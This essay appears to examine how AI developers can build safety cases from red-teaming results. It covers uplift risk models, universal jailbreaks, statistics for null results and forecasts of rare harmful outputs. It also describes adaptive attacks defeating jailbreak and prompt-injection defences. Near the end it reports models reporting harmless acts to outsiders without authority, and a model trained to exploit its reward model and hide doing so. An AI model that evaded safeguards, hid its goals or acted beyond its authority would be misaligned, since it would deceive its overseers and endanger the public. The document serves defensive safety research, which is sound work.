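R = aD ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

The integral averages the chance of success over attempts of every length. Multiplying it by *a* gives the expected number of successes per year, and multiplying that by *D* gives the expected damage per year.

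A second formula connects the red-team results to the chance of success:

p_post(r/Q + E(r)) = p_pre(r/Q)

An attacker needs r/Q days to make r requests without safeguards, and r/Q + E(r) days with them. The attacker ends up with the same answers, and therefore the same chance of success, but later. An attacker with limited time gets fewer answers.

The uplift is the difference between the risk with the safeguarded assistant and the risk with no assistant:

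uplift = R_post − R_none

The paper's formula for R_none uses p_pre where, by the paper's definitions, it should use p_none. This appears to be a misprint, but it would matter to anyone who copied the formula.

### A worked example

Suppose Juniper's developer expects ten attempts a year, each lasting 100 days, and $1 billion of damage from each success. An attacker makes five requests a day, or 500 in a 100-day attempt if Juniper is unprotected. All these numbers are invented for illustration.

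The red team finds that evading the safeguards adds 0.2 days per request. Each request takes 0.2 days of the attacker's time without safeguards, so the safeguards double this to 0.4 days. In 100 days the attacker can make 250 requests, which would have taken 50 days without safeguards. If an attacker has a 2 per cent chance of success after 50 days with the unprotected model, they have the same chance after 100 days with the protected model.

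| Situation | Chance of success per attempt | Expected harm per year | Uplift per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI assistant | 1% | $100 million | None |
| Juniper without safeguards | 5% | $500 million | $400 million |
| Juniper with safeguards | 2% | $200 million | $100 million |
| Juniper after a universal jailbreak removes the evasion cost | 5% | $500 million | $400 million |

The misprinted formula would put the risk without AI at $500 million, and the developer would conclude that releasing Juniper prevents $300 million of harm a year.

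In the example, every attacker needs the same amount of time to evade the safeguards, but real attackers differ. If one attacker in ten has a jailbreak that takes no time, the average chance of success is 2.3 per cent and the uplift is $130 million. A developer that averaged the evasion times before calculating the chance of success would get a lower uplift, about $116 million if the chance rises evenly between 50 and 100 days. Developers therefore need to keep the spread of their testers' results as well as the average.

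The calculation also shows why a large increase in the time needed to find a jailbreak may reduce risk by much less. The AI Security Institute reports that experts took 40 times as long to find jailbreaks for biological misuse on one model as on another released six months earlier. By contrast, The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that the institute developed a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards in six hours.

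Suppose an attacker on Juniper could also find a universal jailbreak in six hours and then use it freely. The attacker would lose less than one working day out of 100, and the uplift would be about $395 million. If the search took 40 times as long, it would take 30 eight-hour days, leaving 70 for the attack. If the chance of success again rises evenly, the uplift would be $220 million. The 40-fold increase in search time reduces the added risk by less than half because the attacker needs to find the jailbreak only once.

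### When a universal jailbreak appears

Because the estimate may become outdated soon after release, Clymer and colleagues add three policies. The developer releases the assistant only if the estimated risk is below the threshold. After release, the developer keeps red-teaming, giving testers months to search for jailbreaks and money to buy them, as an attacker might. If the estimate is heading above the threshold, the developer strengthens the safeguards or restricts access within one month.

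To check whether a month is fast enough, they simulate a sudden and complete failure of the safeguards:

1. The simulation gives each attempt a random start date.
2. Each attacker's chance of success at first rises slowly, along the curve for the protected assistant.
3. On a chosen day, a universal jailbreak becomes available. Attackers keep the progress they have made, and from then on their chance of success rises along the faster curve for the unprotected assistant.
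4. After many runs, the researchers plot how the expected harm per year changes over time.

In the published example, the risk starts to rise quickly but takes three months to cross the threshold, because attackers still have weeks or months of work to do even when the assistant answers everything. If the developer fixes the safeguards or withdraws the assistant within one month, the risk stays below the threshold.

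The same delay occurs with Juniper. An attacker halfway through a 100-day attempt when the jailbreak appears has made 125 requests, as much progress as 25 days without safeguards. The remaining 50 days bring the total to 75 days' worth. Only an attacker who starts after the jailbreak appears gets the full 100 days' worth, and that takes more than three months.

Whether a one-month response is fast enough depends on how quickly the uplift grows and where the threshold is set. Suppose attackers succeed only at the end of an attempt, and their chance of success rises evenly from 2 to 5 per cent as their progress increases from 50 to 100 days' worth. The uplift then grows by $3 million for each day after the jailbreak appears. With a threshold of $250 million, the company has 50 days to respond. With a threshold of $150 million, it has less than 17 days, so a one-month response would be too slow.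 Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that their choice of one month is arbitrary, and the three-month delay also depends on the inputs to their example.

Fixing a jailbreak also doesn't undo the help attackers have already received. If the company fixed the jailbreak after 30 days, the uplift would have reached $190 million. It would stay at that level for another ten weeks as attackers who had used the jailbreak finished their attempts.

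The simulation assumes, for simplicity, that a jailbroken assistant gives as much help as an unprotected one, that an attacker's rate of progress depends only on the chance of success so far and the assistant in use, and that the jailbreak does not change how many attempts people make or when. The first assumption probably overstates the risk, since bans may still slow attackers down. The last is harder to defend, because a widely shared jailbreak could attract new attackers or lead others to resume abandoned attempts. New attackers would still need months, so fixing the jailbreak quickly would stop most of them, but someone who returned to an old attempt might be close to finishing.

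The published pseudo-code for the simulation also appears to count an attacker's progress before the jailbreak twice. That error would overstate the risk.

### Noticing and fixing a jailbreak in time

The one-month period begins when the developer notices that the risk is rising, which may be long after the jailbreak first appears. If Juniper's developer has 50 days before the uplift crosses its threshold and needs 30 to respond, it must notice the jailbreak within 20 days.

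Developers may miss jailbreaks that outsiders try to report. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, found that among leading developers, only OpenAI and Anthropic had a dedicated way to report jailbreaks. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed xAI, now SpaceXAI, a universal jailbreak with redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon, and received only an automated response. A developer that promises in its safety case to fix jailbreaks within a month would need evidence that someone reads such reports and acts on them.

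The developer also has to show that its fix works. After the UK institute found the universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, OpenAI updated its safeguards several times. According to The Decoder, a configuration problem prevented the institute from verifying the final version.

Restricting access is the last resort, and a company can do it quickly, as Anthropic did in June 2026. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June. Three days later, after learning of the bypass that Amazon's researchers had found, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using the model. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended the model for everyone. It trained a new classifier and restored access on 1 July.

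The response took no more than a month, but the government forced the suspension, so the episode does not show that a developer would withdraw a popular product by choice. A suspension would probably not have been necessary under the uplift model, because the bypass added little to what attackers could already do. Anthropic found that several weaker models could identify the same software flaws, and that every model it tested could reproduce the one demonstration of an attack.

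### The claim tree

Clymer and colleagues arrange the whole argument as a tree, in which each claim depends on the claims nested beneath it:

- The assistant does not raise the risk of a given class of harm above the threshold.
  - The only way it could do so is by helping novices along the one route to harm that the developer has studied.
  - It will not do so along that route while the safeguards and policies are in place.
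    - The developer will correct the deployment within one month of seeing the risk rise.
    - The evaluations give a cautious upper limit on the risk one month ahead.
      - The main red-team exercise does not overstate the safeguards.
      - The estimate of the time lost to bans is cautious.
      - The uplift model does not understate the present risk.
      - The simulation does not understate how quickly risk would grow if the safeguards failed.
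    - That upper limit is below the threshold.
  - The safeguards will stay in place and remain effective.

The hours testers spend on attacks bear directly on the claims about the main exercise and bans. Most of the other claims rest on the developer's own policies or the judgement of experts, and more red teaming cannot correct errors in them. For example, if Juniper could also help a novice along a second route that nobody studied, the estimate would leave out that risk however thoroughly the testers had covered the first route.

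The claim about the main exercise depends on further claims about the requests, the safeguards under test, the testers and the model's behaviour. To support the last of these, Clymer and colleagues argued in 2025 that models did not seem able to fake good behaviour reliably enough to get through safety testing. A developer would have to recheck this for every new model.

The claim that the safeguards will stay in place depends partly on a judgement that no outsider is likely to be both willing and able to remove them. The claim also needs evidence about the company's computer security, because someone might steal the model. Attacks on the public product do not provide that evidence.

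### Testing the six assumptions

Clymer and colleagues list six assumptions behind the uplift model. They say that some are false but that a developer can make all of them conservative, meaning that any error would overstate the risk.

1. Novices succeed only if they spend at least two weeks. This is plausible for a biological weapon, but someone might carry out a damaging cyberattack in a day.
2. The number of attempts per year is fixed, and they are spread evenly over time. A capable assistant could encourage people who would otherwise never have tried. If Juniper's release doubled the number of attempts to 20, the expected harm with safeguards would be $400 million and the uplift $300 million.
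3. Attempts are independent. Links between attempts do not change the expected harm if the chance of success for each is right, but they make several disasters in the same year more likely. If attackers share a jailbreak, the chances themselves change.
4. The assistant affects risk only through the time an attempt takes. It could also help an attacker do more damage. If attacks with Juniper's help caused $2 billion of damage each, the uplift with safeguards would again be $300 million.
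5. Attackers make the same requests, in the same order, as they would without safeguards. In practice they might look up easy facts elsewhere and use jailbreaks only for the most valuable questions. If 50 answers provided most of the benefit, an attacker could get them for ten days of evasion.
6. Attackers want a fixed number of answers per day and gain little from more. This suits a person working in a laboratory better than someone who runs many AI agents at once.

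*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) models AI's effect on more of these quantities. It presents nine risk models and estimates how AI changes the number of attackers, how often they attack, how often they succeed and how much harm they do. A developer could add similar terms to the uplift model, but would then have to estimate more numbers that a red team cannot measure.

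The comparison with a world without AI raises a separate difficulty, because an attacker refused by one model can try another. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard (2026)*, the nonprofit FAR.AI reports what it would cost an attacker with its tools to find a universal jailbreak, defined as one that works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a field. For Grok 4.5, finding one that worked in every field tested cost $58. For Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak and estimated that finding one would cost more than $14,000. The example safety case allows novices any budget under $30,000, so some could afford even that, although a real attacker would not have FAR.AI's tools.

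Suppose that a poorly protected rival already gives Juniper's attackers a 4 per cent chance of success. If the company counted only what Juniper adds to existing AI models, the uplift from releasing it without safeguards would be $100 million. That equals the uplift with safeguards measured against a world without AI. Several developers could each report a small uplift on this basis while the total risk remained high. Developers therefore have to state in a safety case which other models the baseline includes.

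### Where the method fits badly

The method works best when an attacker needs a lot of help over a long period. In the worked example, the safeguards delayed the attacker by 50 days because the attacker needed answers to 250 requests. With the same delay per request, an attacker who needed only ten answers would lose two days.

The response policy also fails when harm happens faster than the developer can respond. For example, if a universal jailbreak lets someone cause a disaster within days, a developer that takes a month to react will be too late. Clymer and colleagues leave open how to handle such threats.

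They also expect difficulty when there are many routes to harm, because a short list of requests cannot represent them all. They suggest testing a task that is especially easy or close to legitimate work. If people cannot jailbreak the model for that task, they probably cannot do so for the rest, but the developer would need evidence or expert judgement to support this inference.

All three problems are common in cybersecurity, so the method seems better suited to biological weapons, but there is less data on biological attacks. In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) applied a similar calculation to both subjects, multiplying the number of attacks by their chance of success and the harm from each. They produced a figure for cyber risk, but they judged the evidence on biological risk too limited and did not assign even illustrative values to the number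 of attacks or the harm from each.

Anterola and colleagues also explain why the chance of success is hard to estimate for biological attacks. An attacker must get through several stages, and the overall chance is the product of the chances at each one. AI helps most with stages that depend on information, while others depend on materials and practical skill. If an attacker would get through all the practical stages only one time in 50, even perfect information cannot raise the overall chance above 2 per cent. However, there may be several ways to complete a stage, and an estimate that considers only one will be too low. Existing tests mostly measure the informational stages, so the developer has to guess the chances for the rest.

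### Whether an uncertain estimate is useful

The estimate of Juniper's uplift is proportional to both the number of attempts and the damage from each. If the company thinks there could be between one and 100 attempts a year, the uplift could be between $10 million and $1 billion, and another thousand hours of red teaming would not narrow that range.

In *Safety case template for frontier AI*, Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) stated the threshold for their cyberattack safety case in words rather than as a number. They argued that numerical thresholds "cannot currently be evaluated reliably", and that tying test results to one would suggest more rigour than the field can offer.

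Clymer and colleagues accept that theirs is a toy model with highly uncertain inputs, but argue that an uncertain model is generally more helpful than none. A developer that refuses to estimate the number of attackers must still decide whether to release its product, and that decision involves a judgement about the risk. Written estimates let other people see and challenge that judgement. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* also argues for publishing uncertain figures, because they help experts find exactly where they disagree. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) adds that such a model can show which inputs are most uncertain, and so where further tests would help most.

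This reply is convincing for some uses of the number. In the worked example, the safeguards remove three quarters of the uplift, and that fraction stays the same however many attempts there are and however much damage each one does. The fraction still depends on the estimated chances of success, but a developer can use it to compare two sets of safeguards without knowing how many attackers there are. The developer can also compare safeguards with measures outside the product, such as better preparation, which would halve the uplift if it halved the damage from each attack.

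Showing that risk is below a threshold requires much more evidence. The cyber estimate by Anterola and colleagues illustrates how uncertain numbers can still support the conclusion that harm is above one. They estimate that public access to a model as capable as Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview would cause about $68 billion a year in additional harm, based on an estimate that cybercrime already costs the world $500 billion. Even if the current cost were as low as $100 billion, the additional harm would still be far above the $1 billion they use as a reference point.

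Their model's result for restricted access is much less certain. To bring the expected harm below $1 billion, safeguards would have to reduce exposure to about 1.5 per cent of its level under public access. They assume their own figures for how well safeguards work and cite no sources for them. They call for audits to replace these assumptions with measurements, such as how often false identities pass the company's checks, users evade monitoring, and jailbreaks succeed.

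A developer can allow for uncertainty by choosing pessimistic inputs, but the errors multiply. If Juniper's developer doubled its estimates of the number of attempts, the damage from each and the added chance of success, the estimated uplift would rise from $100 million to $800 million. Clymer and colleagues warn that evaluations this cautious may raise false alarms and burden companies unnecessarily.

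## What it proves when red teamers find no way through

A developer can draw an evasion-cost curve only if some of its testers succeed, and in some exercises nobody does. Cunningham and colleagues, for example, stress that no tester found a universal jailbreak for the latest version of Anthropic's classifiers. To use such a result in a safety case, the developer has to justify inferring from the testers' failure that attackers will rarely succeed.

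### The rule of three

Surgeons face the same problem when none of their patients has yet suffered a particular complication. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) remind them that if an event has not happened in any of n patients, and n is more than 30, the upper limit of the 95 per cent confidence interval for its probability is 3/n.

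The formula comes from the chance of seeing no events at all. If each trial succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of no success in n trials is (1 − p)^n. The upper limit is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5 per cent:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

Suppose 200 testers attack Juniper and none gets through. The upper limit on the attackers' success rate is then 1.5 per cent, so about 150 of 10,000 comparable attackers could succeed without contradicting the test. To lower the limit to one in 10,000, the company would need 30,000 testers, all of whom failed.

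The true rate may be far below the upper limit. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* (2002) warns that using the limit as a cautious estimate in further calculations can backfire. The usual alternative is to start from a neutral assumption about the rate and update it with the test result, but different neutral assumptions give conflicting answers. If Juniper's developer starts by treating every success rate as equally likely, its average estimate after the test is about 50 successes among 10,000 attackers. If it starts from the Jeffreys prior, another standard choice, the estimate is about 25.

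The paper recommends using all the available information, which for AI safeguards includes the record of earlier tests. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, states that the institute had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested. Given that record, a null result from a less skilled team may be stronger evidence of the team's limits than of the safeguards' strength.

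*Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, recommends asking how thoroughly investigators looked for harm, how many patients they studied and for how long. The same questions apply to Juniper. If the automated grader recognizes only half of the successful attacks, the upper limit doubles to 3 per cent. If each tester worked for one day, the limit applies only to attackers who give up after a day.

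### Why attackers are not independent trials

The rule of three treats 200 testers as 200 independent draws from the population of attackers. But if many of them start with the same published jailbreaks, a safeguard that stops one will probably stop the others. If the 200 testers try only 40 distinct approaches, the upper limit is closer to 7.5 per cent.

Real attackers also share what they find. If each tester or attacker has a one in 10,000 chance of discovering a universal jailbreak, the 200 testers have a 98 per cent chance of finding none. But there is a 63 per cent chance that at least one of 10,000 attackers will find one. That person can publish it, and almost anyone who reads the post can then use it.

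Anthropic's early exercises show that a safeguard can be broken even when the success rate is low. None of the 183 participants in its first bounty succeeded, which puts an upper limit of 1.6 per cent on the success rate. In the later public demonstration, four people broke the safeguard by getting every answer. They were at most 1.2 per cent of those who took part, which is within that limit.

Attackers can also choose where to attack. AISI found that the same model could be much easier to jailbreak for some kinds of harmful request than for others. Even within one kind, some systems answered certain harmful requests without any jailbreak. If Juniper's 200 testers split evenly among ten subjects, only 20 test each subject, and an attacker may need to break through in only the weakest one.

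Counting hours instead of people avoids some of these problems. Anthropic's testers spent about 1,736 hours on its latest classifiers. If every hour of work had the same chance of producing a universal jailbreak, the rule of three would put the rate of discovery below about one per 580 hours. But people learn as they work. The complete successes in the public demonstration all came near the end, so an hour late in a long search may be more likely to succeed than an hour at the start.

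### How success grows with repeated attempts

Automated attackers make it possible to measure what persistence achieves. If one attempt at a request succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k independent attempts is:

1 − (1 − p)^k

Even a 0.1 per cent chance per attempt becomes a 63 per cent chance after 1,000 attempts.

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, put 313 harmful requests to five small open models without using any jailbreak. With one answer per request, Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6 per cent of the requests harmfully. With 10,000 answers per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74 per cent. For Olmo-3-7B, the most resistant of the five, the share rose from 0.3 to 17.9 per cent. These models had no classifiers or account bans around them, so the figures do not carry over to a product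 like Juniper, but they show that a single refusal is weak evidence that a model will always refuse the same request.

Collecting 10,000 answers to every request is expensive, so researchers have looked for ways to forecast the result from fewer. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, assume that the chance of success varies between requests according to a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1. For a large number of attempts N, the share of requests that an attacker breaks is then approximately:

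share(N) ≈ 1 − C × N^(−α)

Here α describes how many of the requests are very hard to break. The closer it is to zero, the more of them have almost no chance of success, and the more slowly the share grows. C is a constant that also depends on the distribution. A developer that has already measured the share after n attempts does not need to know C:

share(N) ≈ 1 − (1 − share(n)) × (n/N)^α

For example, if 100 attempts per request break 40 per cent of the requests and α is 0.3, the formula predicts 70 per cent after 1,000 attempts and 85 per cent after 10,000.

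Feng and colleagues tested this on 159 harmful requests with three automated attackers and two models. Their predictions from 100 attempts per request of the result of 1,000 were off by an average of 1.66 percentage points. A simpler method, which treats the success rate observed for each request as its true probability, was off by 12.04 points because it assigns no risk to a request if the first 100 attempts all fail. The researchers also found that one attack was less successful than another on the first attempt but overtook it by the fifteenth, so a developer that tests each attack once may prepare for the wrong one.

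Researchers disagree about the shape of the curve. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) describes earlier work in which the negative logarithm of the average success rate fell as a power law, which appears as a straight line on a graph with logarithmic scales. Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, argue that extending such a line can mislead, because its points come from the same samples and so are not independent, and because the pattern in the first hundred attempts may not hold later. They fit a beta distribution and use more of their attempts on the requests that are hardest to break, because those determine what happens after many attempts.

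*Escaping Alignment* (Biroli, 2026) challenges the power law. Biroli's model has fewer extremely hard requests than a beta distribution implies, and its exponent gradually rises with the number of attempts. If the model is right, a developer that assumed a fixed exponent would underestimate attackers who make many attempts. Biroli used results from up to 100 attempts to predict the results of 10,000, but did so on open models far smaller than the ones that need safety cases.

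None of these curves helps much when every attempt on every request fails. The best-fitting beta distribution then gives each request a zero chance of success, so the forecast stays at zero however many attempts an attacker makes. The methods also assume that each attempt is independent of the last. Kazdan and colleagues explicitly exclude attackers who adapt their prompts to earlier results, and Biroli's model excludes them too. Feng and colleagues note that their fitted values apply only to the chosen mix of requests.

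### Forecasting from attacks that failed

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, propose a method that can work before any attack succeeds. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next word. A developer can therefore calculate how likely the model was to give a particular harmful answer, even if it refused each time someone asked. Jones and colleagues call the chance that a query produces the harmful behaviour its elicitation probability. Their forecast has four steps:

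1. Calculate the elicitation probability p of each query in the test.
2. Convert it to a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which rises as p rises.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line, log(1/n) = aψ + b, where 1/n is the fraction of queries that score at least ψ.
4. Extend the line to a larger n, and convert the score back with p = exp(−exp(−ψ)).

The straight line has a basis in extreme value theory, the statistics of rare maxima. Under fairly general conditions, the highest values in a large sample follow one of three patterns, and Jones and colleagues give reasons to expect the one that produces this line.

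Suppose Juniper's developer tests 1,000 attacks. An attack needs at least a one in a million chance of success to rank among the most dangerous 1 per cent, and at least a one in 10,000 chance to rank among the most dangerous 0.1 per cent. If the line continues, the most dangerous attack among 10,000 will have about a one in 460 chance of success, and the most dangerous among 100,000 about one in 60. The developer would probably have seen no attack succeed in its own test.

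Many small chances can also add up. If people make each of n queries once, the chance of at least one harmful answer is:

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

This can be close to 1 even if no single query is likely to succeed.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on attempts to get instructions for 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances from Anthropic's models. They used between 100 and 1,000 queries to forecast the most dangerous query among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true probability 72 per cent of the time. But the average error on a logarithmic scale was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have missed by much more. About a third of the forecasts were too low, which is the more dangerous error because it falsely reassures the developer.

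Most of these tests measured the probability of one specific sentence, although a model can give the same instructions in many different words. A smaller test used full answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku. The researchers predicted whether the most dangerous query would succeed more than half the time, and they were right in 75 per cent of cases.

Measuring full answers requires many samples, and Angell and colleagues offer a way to reduce the number. They alter the model's internal activity to make a version that gives harmful answers more often, sample from that version, and correct for the change:

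estimated probability = average of [h × P_original(answer) / P_altered(answer)]

The value of h is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 for any other. A harmful answer that the altered model gives 100 times as often as the original is weighted by one hundredth. With 500 samples, the researchers could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000. They also found that innocuous rewording could change a request's probability by several orders of magnitude, so an estimate for one wording is a poor guide to another.

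The forecasts by Jones and colleagues depend on future queries resembling the test queries. The researchers did not study attackers who adapt, and they tested forecasts across at most three orders of magnitude in the number of queries, whereas a popular product may receive billions. Because the line is fitted to only ten points, a different set of test queries may also give a different forecast. Separate classifiers complicate the calculation, because the model's own probabilities do not account for whether a classifier would block a harmful answer.

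### Defences retested by adaptive attackers

Researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organizations showed how far an adaptive attacker's success rate can differ from earlier test results. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) retested 12 published defences. The original papers had reported near-zero success rates for attackers against most of them. Some of the defences protected against jailbreaks and others against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads.

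The original tests had mostly replayed known attacks or used general-purpose attack programs with little computing power. Nasr and colleagues instead adjusted their automated attacks to each defence and let them improve over many rounds. They also ran a competition with more than 500 participants. The new attacks succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against most of the defences.

MetaSecAlign, a model trained to resist prompt injection, had a reported attack success rate of 2 per cent on a fixed set of attacks, but an adaptive attack succeeded 96 per cent of the time. PIGuard, the most resistant of four filters, still let 71 per cent of attacks through. Another defence, MELON, relied partly on attackers not knowing how it worked, and an automated attack succeeded 76 per cent of the time without that knowledge and 95 per cent with it. A developer that tests its safeguards against uninformed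 attackers is therefore also relying on the design staying secret.

On a selected group of scenarios, the automated search succeeded 69 per cent of the time, while the human participants together broke every one. The search therefore found no attack in nearly a third of those scenarios, even though one existed.

Nasr and colleagues show that a low success rate for fixed attacks does not imply a low success rate for people who know the defence and keep trying. In their view, a test can at most "fail to prove that the defense is broken". Their study does not show that every safeguard will fail against attackers with realistic resources. They used large computing budgets and did not try to measure how hard each defence was to break. They also tested the defences without the monitoring and account bans that surround a commercial product, and counted individual successes rather than universal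 jailbreaks.

Defences published since then have had mixed results. *Self-Evolving Defense* (2026) reports that a guard which stopped nearly all of a fixed set of jailbreaks failed about one time in three once attackers adapted to it. The paper attributes this to attackers learning from each failure while the guard stays the same. It proposes a defence that keeps updating its own security rules. This may make the product safer, but it also means that the version the red team tested is soon replaced.

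*Defense-as-Skill* (2026) tests SkillSonar, a guard for AI agents, against attackers who could adapt to the finished version. Attacks in all six categories succeeded less often with SkillSonar than with no guard, but the success rate fell from 43.3 to 8.3 per cent in one category and only from 53.3 to 43.3 per cent in another. The attackers had three rounds to refine each attack, so the results are weak evidence about someone who would continue for weeks.

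Anthropic's latest classifiers are a better counterexample, because human testers could change their approach throughout the 1,736 hours of testing. The classifiers also flagged only 0.05 per cent of ordinary traffic in a trial, so their strength did not come from refusing a large share of harmless requests. The result still calls for some caution, because experts found universal jailbreaks that a bounty had missed in the preceding version.

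### How the evidence ages

A null result can go out of date even if the developer changes nothing. AISI's experts broke one system in ten minutes with a publicly known vulnerability. Finding a way through a second system took them 40 times as long, partly because they had to develop a new universal jailbreak. If someone published that method, the next attacker might need only minutes.

Attackers also invent new methods. When Anthropic tested its earlier classifiers further, for example, it found two new classes of attack that could evade them. Better AI models give attackers better tools for finding new methods, so 100 hours of work may achieve more than the same amount of work did a year earlier.

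The product also changes, and a developer cannot assume that a null result still holds for a successor model. The competition between AI agents showed that more capable models are not reliably more resistant to attack. AISI attributes the strength of safeguards mostly to how much effort developers put into them.

Continuous testing replaces an old null result with a more recent one. It can also reveal a trend before any attack succeeds. Jones and colleagues suggest tracking the highest elicitation probability among the queries that a deployed model receives, then using their forecast to estimate how long the developer can continue at low risk. Because the queries come from actual users, this test would also resemble real use more closely.

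A standing bounty gives people who find a jailbreak a reason to report it to the developer. A month without reports is evidence of strong safeguards only if the developer knows that capable people were trying to break them. Capable people may have moved to a programme that pays more, or sold the jailbreaks they found to someone else.

Fast repair limits the damage when testing misses something. Suppose attackers find a new universal jailbreak for Juniper every 60 days. If the company closes each one in five days, a working jailbreak exists for one day in 12. If repairs take 30 days, one exists half the time. With fast repairs, the company can argue that periods of exposure will be short, as in the response-time simulation, without claiming that its safeguards will never fail. Each repair also changes the safeguards, so the company has to check that the change has not introduced another weakness.

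Anyone can download and run an open-weight model. AISI notes that the developer cannot patch downloaded copies, and that users can cheaply undo the model's refusal training and switch off any separate monitors. A failed attack on the original model provides little evidence about these altered copies.

### The strongest claim a null result supports

Suppose 20 outside specialists each spend 150 hours attacking Juniper between March and May, and none gets ten of the 40 requests fulfilled. The company could reasonably claim that specialists with the same skills, tools and information would usually need more than 150 hours to get ten fulfilled against that version of the safeguards, during that period. This claim sets a lower bound on attack effort. It assumes that the specialists really tried, that the grader did not miss their successes, and that the model did not behave more cautiously because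 it recognized the test.

Even a claim that specialists would usually fail should be quantified. If none of 20 testers succeeds, the exact version of the rule of three gives an upper limit of 14 per cent on the success rate, so as many as about one in seven comparable specialists might still succeed within 150 hours. To extend the claim to novices, the company must also argue that novices would do no better than specialists. This is plausible while novices have to find their own method, but not once they can copy one.

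The testers worked 3,000 hours in total, but the lower bound on the time a single attacker would need is still 150 hours. Nobody worked longer than that, so the exercise gives no direct evidence about what an attacker could do with more time. The company should record each unsuccessful tester as needing "more than 150 hours". Leaving unsuccessful testers out of an exercise in which others succeeded would make the safeguards look weaker than they were, while assuming those testers would never succeed would make the safeguards look stronger than they were.

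FAR.AI's $14,000 figure in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* is a similar lower bound, measured in money instead of time. It applies only to the tools FAR.AI used and the versions it tested in July 2026.

A developer can put a bound like this into the uplift model from the earlier example. To be cautious, it can assume that every attacker finds a universal jailbreak as soon as the 150 hours are over. That search would take about 19 eight-hour days out of a 100-day attempt, leaving 81 days of full help from Juniper. The uplift would be about $288 million a year, compared with $400 million without safeguards. To support an estimate of $100 million on the same assumption, the developer would need each tester to fail for 400 hours.

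## Red teaming for a model's own misconduct

In the exercises described so far, the attacker was a person trying to misuse a model. Developers now also have to argue that a model will not itself deceive people, sabotage their work or exceed its authority. OpenAI treats a model's own unauthorized actions as a separate route to cyber harm. This route needs no malicious user, so it exists during development as well as after release.

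Researchers call a model misaligned if it tends to act against its developer's intentions. To look for such tendencies, red-teamers give the model an opportunity and a reason to misbehave, then record what it does. The main result is a rate of misconduct, which depends heavily on the situations the testers choose. Misconduct in 2 per cent of ordinary office tasks would be far more worrying than misconduct in 2 per cent of situations built to tempt the model.

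The model can also behave differently because it is being tested. Clymer and colleagues' example safety case assumes that the model behaves in the test as it would in public use. When the claim is about the model's own conduct, that assumption is the hardest part of the case to defend.

### Where audits enter the safety argument

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) from August makes eight main claims about misalignment. One is that the company's models are very unlikely to have severe misalignment that is pervasive and still unknown. Anthropic supports this claim in four ways:

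- Experience with its earlier models suggests that such misalignment is unlikely.
- Experience with training processes that were adversarial by design suggests that it is somewhat unlikely.
- The training of these particular models is somewhat unlikely to have produced it.
- The alignment assessment, which includes audits of the models' behaviour, makes it unlikely.

None of the four lines of support is enough on its own to justify "very unlikely", so Anthropic needs them to be at least partly independent. But if earlier models passed their audits because they recognized that they were being audited, the first and last lines could fail together.

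*Clear, Compelling Arguments* objects to safety cases that call a system safe "because the developer cannot find issues". It compares AI with aerospace, where engineers rely on decisions made throughout development and treat testing as one step among many. Anthropic's argument about its training process partly answers this objection, but the company considers it weaker than the argument based on the assessment.

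### How an alignment audit works

An alignment audit is a systematic search for misaligned behaviour and its causes. It usually has four steps:

1. Testers build scenarios. They might give Juniper a programming task that it can finish only by opening a file it has no permission to read, and leave a colleague's password in a log. They decide in advance what counts as misconduct.
2. An automated auditor runs the conversations. The auditor is another AI model, which plays the user, invents the results of Juniper's actions and follows up on anything suspicious.
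3. A judge model scores each transcript for behaviour such as deception or exceeding authority.
4. People read the transcripts with the worst scores, and ideally a sample of the others.

Fronsdal, Gupta and colleagues (2025) released a tool of this kind, *Petri*, and tested it on 14 models with 111 starting instructions. Their auditor could return to an earlier point in a conversation and try a different approach, so one instruction could lead to many situations.

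Their results also show why people need to read the transcripts. Some models tried to report wrongdoing to outsiders even when the supposed offence was plainly harmless, such as putting sugar in sweets. A score would show only that the models had acted without authority, while someone reading the transcripts could see that the models were probably responding to the way the story was told.

Automated red teaming has the same weaknesses here as in the search for jailbreaks. The judge can miss misconduct, and an AI auditor may secretly hold back. The auditor's invented replies can also contain inconsistencies that show the model it is being tested.

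### Trials with planted flaws

When an audit finds nothing, the developer needs to know whether the auditors would have found a flaw if there had been one. Researchers can measure this for a particular flaw by training it into a model and asking auditors to look for it without telling them what it is.

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) trained a model to exploit errors in its reward model, the program that scores answers during training. The model had learned, for example, that the reward model gave higher scores to recipes containing chocolate, so it added chocolate where it did not belong. They then trained the model not to admit what it was doing.

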